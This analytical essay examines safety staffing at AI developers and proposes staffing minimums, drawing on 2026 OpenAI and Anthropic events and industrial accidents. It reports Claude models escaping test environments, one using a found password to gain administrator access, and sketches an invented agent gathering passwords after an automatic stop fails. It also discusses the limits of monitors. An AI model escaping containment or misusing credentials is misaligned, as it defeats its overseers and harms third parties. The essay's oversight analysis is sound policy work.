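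Both sides describe much the same arrangement, in which specialists handle separate risks, but they disagree about whether those specialists still form a team. Knowing whether anyone still has the job of combining the results would be more useful than a headcount, since the same number of people may be doing the same tests either way. A model's cyber and self-improvement risks might each be tolerable separately, but the model could be more dangerous if it can use one ability to extend the other. Constantin's original article argues that no single team now has an overall view of the risks, while OpenAI could reply that Jain does. An outsider could test that reply if the company had to name the person responsible for the combined assessment and publish how many people worked on it.

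It also matters who can overrule her. Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*, relaying a report by The Information, says that Mark Chen, the chief research officer, now oversees safety at OpenAI. If that is still so, the executive who wants chips for the next model also has authority over the people who test it. TD Bank's US compliance officer similarly needed a superior's approval for the budget and every hire. One advantage of OpenAI's arrangement is that a research chief can change how a model is trained before a problem reaches the testers.

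### Resignation and dismissals in the autumn of 2026

David Robinson, whose complaints about OpenAI's culture appear earlier, resigned around the end of September 2026. He had led the drafting of the company's current frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. In his three and a half years there, he also oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches, an average of one every three and a half months.

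He considered staying to fight for changes in staffing and culture. But Playtech's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate* reports that his team was so busy developing and testing systems that it had very little time for anything larger. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* likewise reports that he found such changes nearly impossible at the company's pace. These accounts are consistent with understaffing, though a team twice the size might have been just as busy if launches had come twice as fast. In September, a company spokesperson said the summer's incidents happened because models had advanced faster than expected and OpenAI lacked enough measures to detect misaligned behaviour, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

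Robinson also worried about qualifications. In his essay, quoted by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, he said that as far as he knew he never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of making aeroplanes fly safely or running nuclear reactors. Achiam responded publicly that the core of this criticism was "substantial and correct". A staffing minimum that counted only machine learning researchers would not address this lack of experience.

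But Robinson doesn't think more staff would solve the hardest problem. In an interview that Mowshowitz also quotes, he said of alignment, "It’s not that we haven’t got the resources", and added that nobody yet knows how to do it. A staffing minimum can ensure that somebody runs the known tests and responds to alarms, but it can't guarantee the kind of discovery OpenAI hoped Superalignment would make within four years.

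On 1 October, days after Robinson left, OpenAI said it had parted with three researchers for breaking its confidentiality rules, according to another Russian newspaper, Vedomosti. Kommersant says they were dismissed and that the company accused them of passing confidential information to an AI safety organisation. OpenAI has good reasons to protect its secrets, and it is unclear from the accusation whether the information concerned staffing, so the dismissals are not evidence of a cut. They could still make other employees more cautious about speaking to outsiders, who have learned most of what they know about OpenAI's safety teams from employees.

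### What OpenAI gave up in 2026

The same summer also provides the best evidence that OpenAI will delay training for the sake of safety. After the attack on Hugging Face, it paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, on its newest models intended for release. The pause lasted two weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. In mid-August, the company's largest planned training run was also on hold. OpenAI writes that it used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring, and that some research continued under tighter controls.

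PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that Meta was speeding up at the time. A firm that cared only about its lead would not have accepted a delay that its rival did not. The attack had probably raised *L*, the loss that OpenAI expected from another accident in the earlier condition for keeping a rule. The pause shows that OpenAI responds to a large and visible danger, but it is weaker evidence about quiet periods, when cutting a backup post would cause no visible harm.

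The new monitoring system adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, and OpenAI said it would not pass this on to customers. This figure has little to do with the 20% pledged in 2023. If the system covered a quarter of OpenAI's computing, it would add only 5% to the total. The system will probably also produce more alerts for people to read.

OpenAI then published unusually detailed figures on how a restriction changed its use of chips. On 7 August, preliminary evidence suggested that Astra, its most capable model, might have critical cyber abilities, and the company moved it into more secure environments. Over the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.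 Those figures imply that Astra-class work had been using about a quarter of the computing analysed and that total use fell by about 2%.

This is partly good news for a staffing minimum. If a rule halted one model until a safety post was filled, the company could use most of the idle chips elsewhere, so complying would cost less than the earlier example assumed. But the halt would also slow the company less. The chips went to other models, and there is no evidence in the figures that safety researchers received any of them.

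Vedomosti, citing Axios, reports that OpenAI again stopped training its most powerful models in late September, after tens of thousands of incidents in which its models behaved in ways that outside experts considered problematic. By November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra. Zvi notes in *AI #195* that the model matches Anthropic's newest model on one index of ability and trails it by three points on another. OpenAI evidently remained among the leaders despite the pauses, although Anthropic's own delays may have helped.

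Safeguards adopted after an accident can disappear once people stop paying attention. In *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, Abdullahi asks whether the next version of the Preparedness Framework will make the August controls permanent. If it does, SB 53 could hold OpenAI to them.

### Was competition the cause?

The clearest sign of competitive pressure came in December 2025, when Altman declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT. Google's Gemini 3 had just beaten OpenAI's model on independent benchmarks, and Anthropic's Claude was getting better at programming. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) cites ten current and former employees who said the company had moved resources from experimental work to ChatGPT. Researchers who didn't work on language models were often refused compute or given too little to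 test their ideas. Chen rejected this account and said long-term research still took up most of OpenAI's compute.

That timing fits one of the tests set out earlier, which is whether cuts cluster around a rival's launch. But the teams that complained worked on images, video and long-range research, and The Irish Times does not report that safety teams lost compute in the same way. OpenAI disbanded Mission Alignment about two months after the code red, which suggests a link but could be a coincidence.

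Superalignment's troubles seem to have come at least as much from a personal dispute as from competition. In November 2023 Sutskever, then a board member, voted to fire Altman. Employees rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever never came back to work. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's problems with compute got worse after this, because it had lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its share. Another said the shortage had existed from the start, in which case the dispute can't have caused all of it. Leike's explanation was that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", which suggests commercial pressure, though a company may favour products even without close rivals.

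OpenAI's leaders have also long had a different idea of where safety work belongs. When Leike left, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the company would learn from rigorous testing and a "very tight feedback loop". This implied more work on models under development and less theory about future ones. On that view, moving safety researchers into the teams that build models makes sense. Some prominent researchers doubted that the work was needed at all. Goldman names Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun among those who considered the dangers of AGI overhyped. If they were right in 2024, OpenAI lost little protection when half of its AGI safety staff left.

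Altman does not take that position. In a later podcast interview, which the Greek site Dnews reports, he said that the world must accept some bad outcomes to get AI's benefits, and that OpenAI and Anthropic differ fundamentally on this. But he ruled out accepting truly catastrophic risks, including a serious loss of control over AI, which Superalignment existed to prevent. A different tolerance for everyday harms therefore doesn't explain why the team was short of compute, although a belief that other teams could do the work better might.

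Reorganisation is the simplest explanation for the Preparedness changes, since nobody appears to have lost a job. Competition could still have prompted the reorganisation. A company preparing to sell shares has to convince investors it can beat its rivals, and may streamline for that reason.

Competition can even create a safety argument for moving faster. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), says the strongest case for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is the need to build defences against other AI (quoted in Willison, 2026). If a company accepts that case, training its next model becomes partly a safety project, and an outsider will struggle to say which chips or engineers count towards a safety minimum. Pachocki also writes that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd", and Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports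 that he wants voluntary slowdowns and mandatory safety rules. The two-firm example predicts this position for a company that would accept a limit if its rivals had to accept it too.

Competition clearly influenced how OpenAI divided its resources, but the evidence that it caused the changes to any particular safety team is circumstantial. The evidence is clearer on what allowed those changes. Superalignment had a publicly pledged percentage of compute and a co-founder in charge, but managers could refuse its requests every quarter without breaking any enforceable rule.

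## Counts of safety staff at AI developers and the transfers of 2026

The departures from OpenAI's safety teams are hard to interpret because outsiders don't know how many people worked on safety to begin with. AI developers declined to give a Bloomberg Opinion columnist that number in early 2026, so the columnist asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to estimate it. The column, which Mint carried in March, estimates that 373 people worked full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4% of the four companies' combined staff of more than 11,000.

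### How Glass.ai reached 373

Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources for people doing safety work. Its broad definition of that work included aligning models with human values, keeping them secure and preventing harm to users' mental health. Glass.ai also counted people with general titles such as "member of technical staff", safety fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws.

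The count could be too low or too high. It probably misses some staff, as the column acknowledges. An engineer who monitors models all day may have a profile that mentions only machine learning, or no profile at all. But the count also includes bug bounty participants, who are mostly outsiders doing the work occasionally. Counting them adds people to the safety total who don't belong in the employee total.

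OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic objected that the estimate was too low, but again gave no figures. xAI didn't reply. Anthropic, where Glass.ai found 119 people, said that safety was part of all its key teams' work and that the number "materially understates" how many people have the job of reducing risks. That is plausible, since safety and product work overlap so much. But Anthropic could have published a better number from its own payroll. It may have had a reason not to, since a strict count would look worse than a rival's generous one.

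If Glass.ai missed half of the safety staff, the true total would be 746, still only 6.8% of employees. Anthropic probably had a higher share than the others. Observer's *The 14 Executives Now Driving Anthropic’s Future After Its Labs Buildout* (2026) gives it roughly 2,300 employees at the end of 2025, so its 119 safety staff would be about 5%. The other three companies would then have had 254 safety staff among some 8,700 employees, or about 3%.

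A small team can still have a large effect. According to the column, one person wrote most of Claude's "constitution", the 84 pages of moral guidelines that Anthropic gives its model, and about a dozen people did most of Google DeepMind's Nobel-winning work on proteins. The columnist cites the constitution as a sign of thin resources, but research and writing often depend on a few people. Watching AI agents around the clock takes more than one person, however talented, because nobody can stay awake for all 168 hours of the week.

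### How the definition changes the share

Suppose a developer employs 5,000 people. Of these, 150 work full time on alignment, testing and monitoring, 200 on information security, and 150 on trust and safety, which deals with users who run scams or break other rules. Another 600 engineers each spend one day a week on safety tests.

| Who counts as safety staff | Number | Share of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
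| Alignment, testing and monitoring only | 150 | 3.0% |
| The same, plus information security | 350 | 7.0% |
| The same, plus trust and safety | 500 | 10.0% |
| The same, plus the 600 engineers, counted by time spent | 620 | 12.4% |
| The same, with each of the 600 counted as a whole person | 1,100 | 22.0% |

The company could honestly report any figure from 3% to 22%. If 2,000 of its employees work in sales and administration, it could also raise the figure in the first row to 5% by leaving them out of the total.

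Counting the time spent on safety best reflects the amount of work done, but someone has to record how 600 engineers spend their days, and their managers may want the number to look high. A count of full-time safety staff is easier to verify. Security staff are harder to classify, because a team that protects a dangerous model from theft may also spend much of its week protecting customer data.

The Anthropic Institute is an example of this problem. Anthropic set up the internal think tank in 2026 with around 30 people, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*. They came from three groups, which test models for dangerous abilities, study AI's effects on society, and research economics. An economist who studies job losses may do valuable work without preventing, detecting or stopping any harm from a model. Including or excluding all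 30 would change a total of 119 by about a quarter.

### What Anthropic has disclosed since

In July 2026 an Anthropic spokesperson said that hundreds of employees were assessing risks and fixing weaknesses, according to the news site Arab48. The company had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to its share prospectus, as cited in Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. "Hundreds" could mean 200 people (4% of that headcount) or 900 (17%).

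Anthropic had to tell investors about its costs and risks in its prospectus, but a draft did not disclose what the company spent on safety research, according to *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026). In the draft, Anthropic described safety work as "resource-intensive" and said that it had to divide limited funds between computing power, expensive AI talent and safety.

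Money doesn't look like the tightest of those limits. Zvi notes that Anthropic held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June. At the $400,000 salary assumed earlier, 250 more safety staff would cost $100 million a year, and Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion averages that much every 13 hours. Engineers' time is probably scarcer, because someone who can secure a training cluster could also help build the next model.

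Anthropic has been more open about computing power. About 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety, according to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*. The company said it counted work as capability if it advanced safety and capability equally. A staffing figure with a similar explanation would be more useful than "hundreds", even if critics disliked the definition.

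Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research the company's models perform, how well it oversees AI agents, and how it allocates computing power. None of these measurements counts staff, but the figures on agents give some idea of the work oversight involves. In August about 30,000 agents were active at a time on Anthropic's main internal platform. Automatic screening blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, which is over 21,000 blocks in the month, or nearly 700 a day. If a person spent three minutes reviewing each block, the reviews would take about 34 hours a day, or 240 hours a week. At 32 hours a week per person, the figure used earlier for a round-the-clock post, the work would need seven or eight people. Anthropic may have people review only some of the blocks, but an outsider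 who knew the size of the team could at least ask whether it does.

### From product work to safety work

Anthropic's safety staffing rose in the second half of 2026, after incidents involving its own models. In July it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models got onto the internet and into other systems during security tests. Its October prospectus described four models that had escaped their test environments in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. One found a stored password and used it to gain administrator access to someone else's system.

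A configuration error had left the test environment connected to the internet, although Anthropic's instructions were to disable web access. The session lasted 34 hours, so it must have run through at least one night. Someone on duty with the authority to stop the test might have ended it sooner, but only if they knew what to look for.

According to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*, Anthropic said on 31 August that it had redirected about 150 product engineers to security work. It said it had also built software that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person.

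A second group of transfers followed in the autumn. By 30 November the company had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams that train its models and run them for users. It was then moving at least 100 more employees, and Mathur said they included some senior technical leaders. These choices suggest that the company wanted more than a bigger safety headcount, which it could have reached by moving staff it needed less.

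These transfers add up to at least 270 people, if nobody appears in two groups and none had gone back. That is more than twice the 119 safety staff that Glass.ai counted. But Anthropic had also grown from about 2,300 employees to 5,300 in nine months. To keep the share at 5%, it would have needed about 275 safety staff by September, some 155 more than Glass.ai counted. On these rough figures, more than half of the transfers would only have kept safety staff at the same share of the company. Anthropic was also hiring safety staff, so the true share may have risen further.

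METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). If faster progress means more new models to test each year, a safety team that grew by half could still fall behind with its work.

A transferred engineer may also lack the right skills. Product engineers can fix insecure software, but few could judge whether a chatbot's answer would help somebody make a nerve agent. In July Anthropic was advertising for analysts with experience in fields such as biology and explosives, at $200,000 to $250,000 a year.

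### Will the engineers stay?

Anthropic could bring these people back without breaking any public commitment, because it has not promised to keep a particular number of staff on safety work. The starting level is also uncertain, so an outsider who learned in mid-2027 that 400 people worked on safety couldn't tell whether the number had gone up or down.

ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* describes the August move as "seconding" 150 engineers to focus primarily on security. People on secondment normally return to their old jobs, and "primarily" suggests the engineers may do other work in the meantime. But "seconding" is ITPro's word, and CNA's "redirected" doesn't imply a return.

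The type of work is a better indication of how long the staff will be needed. Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Clearing a backlog of that size takes many engineers, but far fewer are needed afterward. Replacing outside software with in-house versions is also temporary work, and Claude is already speeding it up. Monitoring is ongoing, so the company would need to keep its monitoring staff even if it had good reasons to release many of the others.

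The training delay may also have made the autumn transfers easier. Pre-training of the next model was postponed from November to January, so some of the staff who would have run it probably had less urgent work. According to Scripps News, the delay was partly meant to give Anthropic time for the staffing changes. Some of those changes could be undone in January, when the pre-training team will want its staff back to start the next model.

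Two of Amodei's statements are also reasons to expect the change to last. He says no incident or credible concern prompted the delay, so Anthropic may be working to a higher standard rather than recovering from an emergency. He also says the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety progress by January. This resembles a staffing minimum that halts work until a post is filled, except that Anthropic decides what counts as satisfactory and can consider how its rivals are doing.

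In the same statement, the company said it will try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making AI more capable. An evaluator with access to the logs could check that. A comparable promise on staffing would be to keep, say, 60 people on monitoring until a stated date.

Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outside assessors who have nearly the same access as employees. They could look at team lists and ask the transferred engineers what they now do. But the measurements Anthropic has proposed for them to track cover research, oversight and computing power, not staffing, so the public might learn of a fall in staffing only if an evaluator chose to look for it.

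### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic was adding safety staff, but it had weakened its policy on pausing. Its first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in 2023, committed it to withhold any model it found too risky until it had sufficient safeguards. In February 2026 it removed its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, citing competitors' behaviour as a reason. By June it was willing to pause only if rivals at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns AI self improvement could end in lost human control*.

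Yet Anthropic then delayed training without any such agreement. It disclosed in its October prospectus that it had put off pre-training a new base model for more than a month to protect its models and trade secrets from theft. It is unclear whether the six weeks announced in November were in addition to this delay. OpenAI also paused some of its training that year, but neither company had a guarantee that the other would wait.

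Amodei doesn't regard the six-week delay as a pause. In the essay announcing it, he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. A leading company stays close to the front after a six-week delay, but might not after an open-ended pause. Anthropic was also in a strong position that autumn, when Zvi considered its Opus 5.5 clearly the best model available, so the delay is weaker evidence of what the company would do if it were three months behind.

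Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that training pauses could delay revenue and leave it trailing its competitors. Zvi concluded that the company would accept embedded evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the whole industry did. He also thought the prospectus played down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and the November delay suggests he was right.

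Anthropic's shares, which it had listed on 19 November, rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay. Other news may have moved the price, and one day's trading is weak evidence of how shareholders would react if a rival released a better model during the delay. Still, the rise doesn't support the claim that the stock market would never tolerate more safety staff.

An earlier change to the policy shows why a written staffing level would matter. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth tier of safeguards, including early-warning tests, before it trained a model that needed the third. Claude Opus 4 reached the third tier in May 2025. By then the policy contained general thresholds for the fourth tier but not the detailed tests, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to a revision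 from October 2024. Anthropic may have had good technical reasons for the revision, but Obsolete could challenge it because the original promise was in writing.

So far the transfers look more like a response to a dangerous year than a staffing minimum. The August move followed the incidents within weeks, and much of the work is finite. That judgement will need revising if the pre-training engineers are still on safety work after the next model has begun training and a rival has released a better one. An embedded evaluator could check by comparing the team lists from November with new ones requested in June.

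## How to set a staffing minimum for an AI developer

Anthropic's transfers put more people on safety work without setting how many must stay there. A developer or regulator has to decide which work a minimum should protect before setting the number. A single minimum for "safety staff" would let a company meet the count with researchers while leaving its monitoring desk empty at night, so each safety function needs its own rule.

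### Matching the rule to the work

The figures in this table are examples, not recommendations.

| Safety function | Kind of rule | What it might require |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs and deployed agents | Post | Two qualified people on duty at all hours |
| Authority to stop a run | Post | At least one of them may pause any run without asking |
| Incident response | Post, on call | A named team that can start work within 30 minutes |
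| Reviewing alerts | Workload | Enough people to judge every alert within a day |
| Testing before release | Workload | Enough people to finish a fixed list of tests before launch |
| Security | Post and workload | Someone watching for intruders, and enough people to fix known flaws on time |
| Internal review | Named role | A reviewer who did not build the model |
| Safety research | Share | A fraction of technical staff or research budget |

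Monitoring needs a post that is staffed around the clock, because a team of 40 who all start at nine can't stop a run at 3 a.m. Tests and most alerts can wait a few hours, so the minimum for that work should be enough staff time to handle the number of cases. The minimum for safety research can't be calculated this way, because nobody knows how many hours it would take to learn to control a model much smarter than people. Setting it as a share of total staff at least makes safety research grow with the rest of the company.

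### Crews sized for an ordinary day

Basing a staffing minimum on how many people the work takes now can be dangerous, as the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005 showed. It killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007).

One control room operator was running three units. BP had estimated that running all three steadily would take about 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift, but that morning he also had to restart part of one unit. The Board cites a study in which operators' workload more than doubled when a plant was not running normally. If the three units took equal time and the restart doubled the work on only one, the total would have been 14 hours.

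Internal reviews in 1999 and 2001 had recommended a second control room operator during startups, but managers provided one only for certain stages. The operator had also worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row.

Comparisons with rivals influenced the refinery's staffing. In 1994 Amoco, which owned the refinery before merging with BP, calculated that it could save $22 million to $33 million by cutting headcount 18% at two refineries, to match the leaner plants in an industry index. Crews of that size would have had no spare workers for busy periods or absences. In 1999 BP cut fixed costs by nearly 25% and merged two units' control room jobs into one. AI developers could repeat this if regulators based a minimum on the industry average, because each company's cuts would lower the minimum for the others.

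Faulty instruments also contributed to the explosion. Shortly beforehand, one showed about 8 feet of liquid when the tower held 158 feet, and a separate alarm had failed. A second operator would have seen the same false reading, but two people would have had more time to notice that liquid was flowing in and not out.

The role of staffing cuts at Bhopal, India, is harder to establish. In December 1984 a Union Carbide pesticide plant there released toxic gas that killed thousands of people. *Impressions of Bhopal* (Macleod, 2014) describes "savage cuts in staffing, maintenance and training" the year before, while the plant was losing money. In the official Indian account, water reached a chemical tank during pipe cleaning because nobody had inserted a barrier, an omission linked to cuts in the maintenance crew. But Macleod counts at least four competing theories, including sabotage.

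Shrivastava's *Long-term recovery from the Bhopal crisis* lists 16 failures inside the plant, including staff cuts and the failure of all four devices meant to contain the gas on the night of the leak. Union Carbide had therefore reduced its crew while the backup equipment was out of service. A staffing minimum for an AI developer should require more people on duty whenever an automatic safeguard is switched off.

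### The Health and Safety Executive's test

Around 2000, the UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), noticed that chemical sites were cutting their operating crews. It commissioned a method for judging whether a crew was too small. Brabazon and Conlin (2001) developed the method at the consultancy Entec and described it in *Assessing the safety of staffing arrangements for process operations*. On its *Human factors* page, HSE calls the method essential guidance for assessing staffing before and after a change.

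The first part tests the crew against specific accidents, including those with the worst consequences and the heaviest workload. Assessors record who is on duty, where each person is and how long the crew has before the situation becomes unrecoverable. They repeat the test for nights and weekends if staffing differs then.

They then work through eight trees of mostly yes-or-no questions. For example, they check whether the operator ever leaves the control room and, if so, whether a dangerous fault could become unrecoverable before he gets back, how he would learn of an alarm, and what would happen if the device that alerts him failed. Other questions cover whether operators have the information they need, whether helpers can arrive in time, and whether someone else will phone the emergency services so that the operators can concentrate. An arrangement fails if the answers reveal a gap that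 the site can't justify.

At one trial site, a single operator ran the control room and sometimes left it to go into the plant. Assessors asked what a contractor who had caused a toxic gas leak would do if the room was empty. Two contractors knew to call site security, but the site still decided to put up a notice. The test also confirmed that the site could not reliably detect a leak at night if the lone operator was incapacitated.

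The second part rates the organisation on about a dozen "ladders", covering areas such as fatigue, training and how managers handle change. Each runs from poor practice to best practice, with a line marking what is acceptable. A site can't skip a rung, so regular drills don't help its rating if new operators get no formal training. Brabazon and Conlin decided against an overall score because strong results in one area could hide weak ones in another.

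A company proposes a crew, and the method tests whether it is too small but doesn't calculate a minimum. A site that fails may be able to pass by moving tasks or improving equipment instead of hiring. Brabazon and Conlin consider the method resistant to manipulation, but the trials covered two companies and only some of the possible accidents. One person at an industry seminar called the method "very subjective and dependent on the auditor".

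The method also works only where managers use it. The Energy Institute's guide to applying it, *Safe Staffing Arrangements* (2004), came from a working group whose chairman worked for BP's British oil business. The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery happened 11 months later in the United States, where HSE has no authority.

### One night at an invented AI developer

Suppose that at 3 a.m. on a Sunday an AI agent in a training run gets onto the internet and starts collecting passwords. The automatic stop fails. The company has 40 minutes before the agent can break into another firm's systems. One human monitor is on duty, and only a manager on call at home is allowed to stop a run.

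| Step | Minutes if a manager must approve | Minutes if the monitor can pause the run |
|---|---|---|
| Finish another alert and open this one | 5 | 5 |
| Work out what the agent is doing | 15 | 15 |
| Reach the manager | 10 | – |
| Manager logs in and decides | 15 | – |
| Stop the run | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 50 | 25 |

Under the existing arrangement, the response is ten minutes too slow. Giving the monitor authority to pause the run fixes this without hiring anybody. But if the alert arrives at the start of the monitor's half-hour meal break, the response takes 55 minutes, which is again too slow. A second person on duty would cover the break, so the company has a reason to set the minimum at two. Filling both positions around the clock takes ten or eleven people, as calculated earlier.

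Two monitors could still fail together if their alerts and phones ran on the network the agent had entered. HSE's method calls for a backup that the same fault can't disable.

One of the ladders concerns whether operators will act. If pausing the run wastes $3 million of computing, a monitor who once saw a colleague criticised for a false alarm may still phone the manager first. The company could test this with unannounced night drills in which a harmless program imitates an escape. The drills would also replace the guesses in the table with measured times, which Brabazon and Conlin accept as evidence.

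The 40-minute limit is harder to measure. Chemical engineers can estimate how fast a gas will spread, but a developer may not know how quickly its newest model could do damage, and it has an incentive to assume it has plenty of time. A regulator should therefore choose some of the scenarios and time limits. If the limit were two minutes, no night shift could react soon enough, and the developer would need a more reliable automatic stop before running the model.

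### Calculating staff for alerts and tests

For work that arrives in countable cases, the calculation is:

people needed = cases per week × hours per case ÷ productive hours per person per week.

Suppose a developer's agents produce 1,200 alerts a week that need human judgement, and each takes 15 minutes to review. That is 300 hours of work a week. If each reviewer is available for 32 hours a week and spends seven of them on training, handovers and meetings, 25 hours are left for alerts, so the company needs 12 reviewers.

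If the number of agents doubles and alerts rise to 2,400 a week, the company needs 24 reviewers but still complies with a rule that requires 12. Those 12 can either spend seven and a half minutes on each alert, or spend the usual 15 and fall another 1,200 alerts behind every week.

Twelve reviewers were too few even before the doubling. Twelve would be enough only if every productive hour went to an alert and no week were busier than average. If reviewers spent 80% of their productive hours on alerts, the company would need 15. The Texas City operator's routine work alone took up about 88% of his shift.

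A company might also try to count the same people twice. Keeping two monitors on duty around the clock supplies 336 hours a week, so the company could claim that they can handle all 300 hours of alerts and that it needs no separate reviewers. The monitors would then be busy 89% of the time even when nothing had gone wrong. People who fill a post should therefore count toward the workload rule only for hours when somebody else is covering that post.

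A law would do better to set the formula for the minimum than a fixed number of staff. Someone outside the team should time a sample of cases, and the company should recalculate the minimum every month. It should also recalculate before making its monitoring software less sensitive, since TD Bank kept its queues short by leaving most transactions unmonitored. Under HSE's method, a company assesses its staffing before a staffing change and again within six months after it. Six months may be too long for a company whose agents could double in number in that time.

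The number of testers a developer needs depends on the deadline as well as the workload. If a new model needs 40 tests of 30 hours each, eight testers with 25 productive hours a week will take six weeks. If managers decide to release the model in three weeks because a rival has launched, they will need 16 testers or have to drop half the tests. The rule should fix the list of tests before managers set the release date, so that a company short of testers has to launch later.

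### A share of the budget for research

The best-known proposal for a spending floor comes from Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop the methods behind modern AI. In a 2024 article in *Science*, they and their colleagues urged large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. Anthropic's safety work used about 6% of its AI research computing in the sample week described earlier, which is far less than a third, though computing is only part of a budget.

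A floor of a third would require a developer to spend another $1 on safety for every $2 it added to other research. But the figure reflects a view of priorities rather than an estimate of how much safety work there is to do. Money may also not be the main obstacle, as Robinson said of alignment at OpenAI.

Relabelling is a bigger problem for a minimum set as a share of spending than for one that requires a particular post. A developer that spends $60 million of a $900 million research budget on safety would need to raise that to $300 million to meet a minimum of one third. It could do so without starting any new projects by reclassifying $150 million spent on making models follow instructions, $50 million on security and $40 million on moderating users. Or it could move $720 million of model training into its product budget, leaving a research budget of $180 million, of which the original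 $60 million is a third.

To keep a developer from relabeling capability work as safety work, a rule could adopt the convention Anthropic used for its computing figures, which counts work as capability if it advances safety and capability equally. The rule can also count all model training, whichever department pays, so that moving training to another department's budget doesn't help meet the minimum. A smaller share with a strict definition may then protect more safety research than a large share with a loose one. In this example, a strict 10% would add $30 million of safety research, while a loosely defined one-third share would add nothing.

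### Whether AI systems count as staff

Developers already use AI for much of their safety work, and people could not replace it in some of that work. At one second each, a billion of the screening decisions that Anthropic's software made in August 2026 would take people about 278,000 hours, or a month's full-time work for roughly 2,000 employees. If a staffing minimum gave no credit for this software, or for Anthropic's automated search for jailbreaks, the developer would have to pay people to duplicate the software's work.

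The automatic stop that failed at OpenAI in 2026 is evidence against counting AI monitors toward the staffing minimum. An AI monitor may also share the weaknesses of the model it watches, especially if one company trained both. A developer can start another 100 copies of a monitor in minutes, but they would tend to miss the same things, so they would not be as useful as 100 separate reviewers.

Research on control rooms gives some support to both positions. Brabazon and Conlin describe experiments that varied crew size and control room type at a Finnish nuclear plant and a Norwegian laboratory. An extra person helped when operators had to piece information together themselves, but made little difference when advanced displays did it for them. Yet the computerised systems increased workload, especially for small crews. In another study, people did best when they chose the action and the computer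 carried it out, and did worse when the computer helped with the thinking. Those computers were far less capable than today's AI, so the results are a reason to test a combined team rather than assume it will do better or worse.

A reasonable compromise is to let AI reduce the hours per case but not fill a post. If an AI summary cuts the time for each alert from 15 minutes to five, the 1,200 alerts take 100 hours and need four reviewers instead of 12, before any allowance for busy weeks. The developer should first have to show, using alerts with known answers, that reviewers catch as many problems with the summaries as without them. If the AI closes some alerts itself, people should recheck a random sample.

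Under the rule, AI therefore can't take over at least one kind of work, even if it becomes good at it. A developer could seek an exception by running its night-time drills with and without the second person, much as NuScale used control room tests to justify a smaller crew. The regulator should require new drills when the developer changes the monitoring model or the model being monitored.

### Qualifications, independence and supply

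*Staffing Levels and Task Organisation*, from the UK's nuclear regulator, ONR, defines staffing as having enough "Suitably Qualified and Experienced Persons" to stay in control under all foreseeable circumstances. At the Texas City refinery, extra staff would have helped little unless they knew the unit. The supervisor responsible for it left for a family emergency, and the other supervisor on shift knew so little about the unit that the U.S. Chemical Safety Board doubts he could have helped. Two technicians who did know it were working elsewhere in the refinery, where they earned more.

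Passing a recent drill on the systems now running would be a better test of a monitor's competence than a degree or job title. HSE's training ladder includes a minimum time each month in the control room for anyone who covers for an operator. A similar requirement would stop a developer from staffing the night desk with product engineers just for the week of an audit. Testers would need a separate check in their own field, such as biology.

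Independence matters most for internal review and for stopping a run. Monitors who have the authority to pause a run may be unable to use it in practice if the executive responsible for the launch also sets their bonuses. At least one internal reviewer should have had no part in building the model and should gain nothing from an earlier release.

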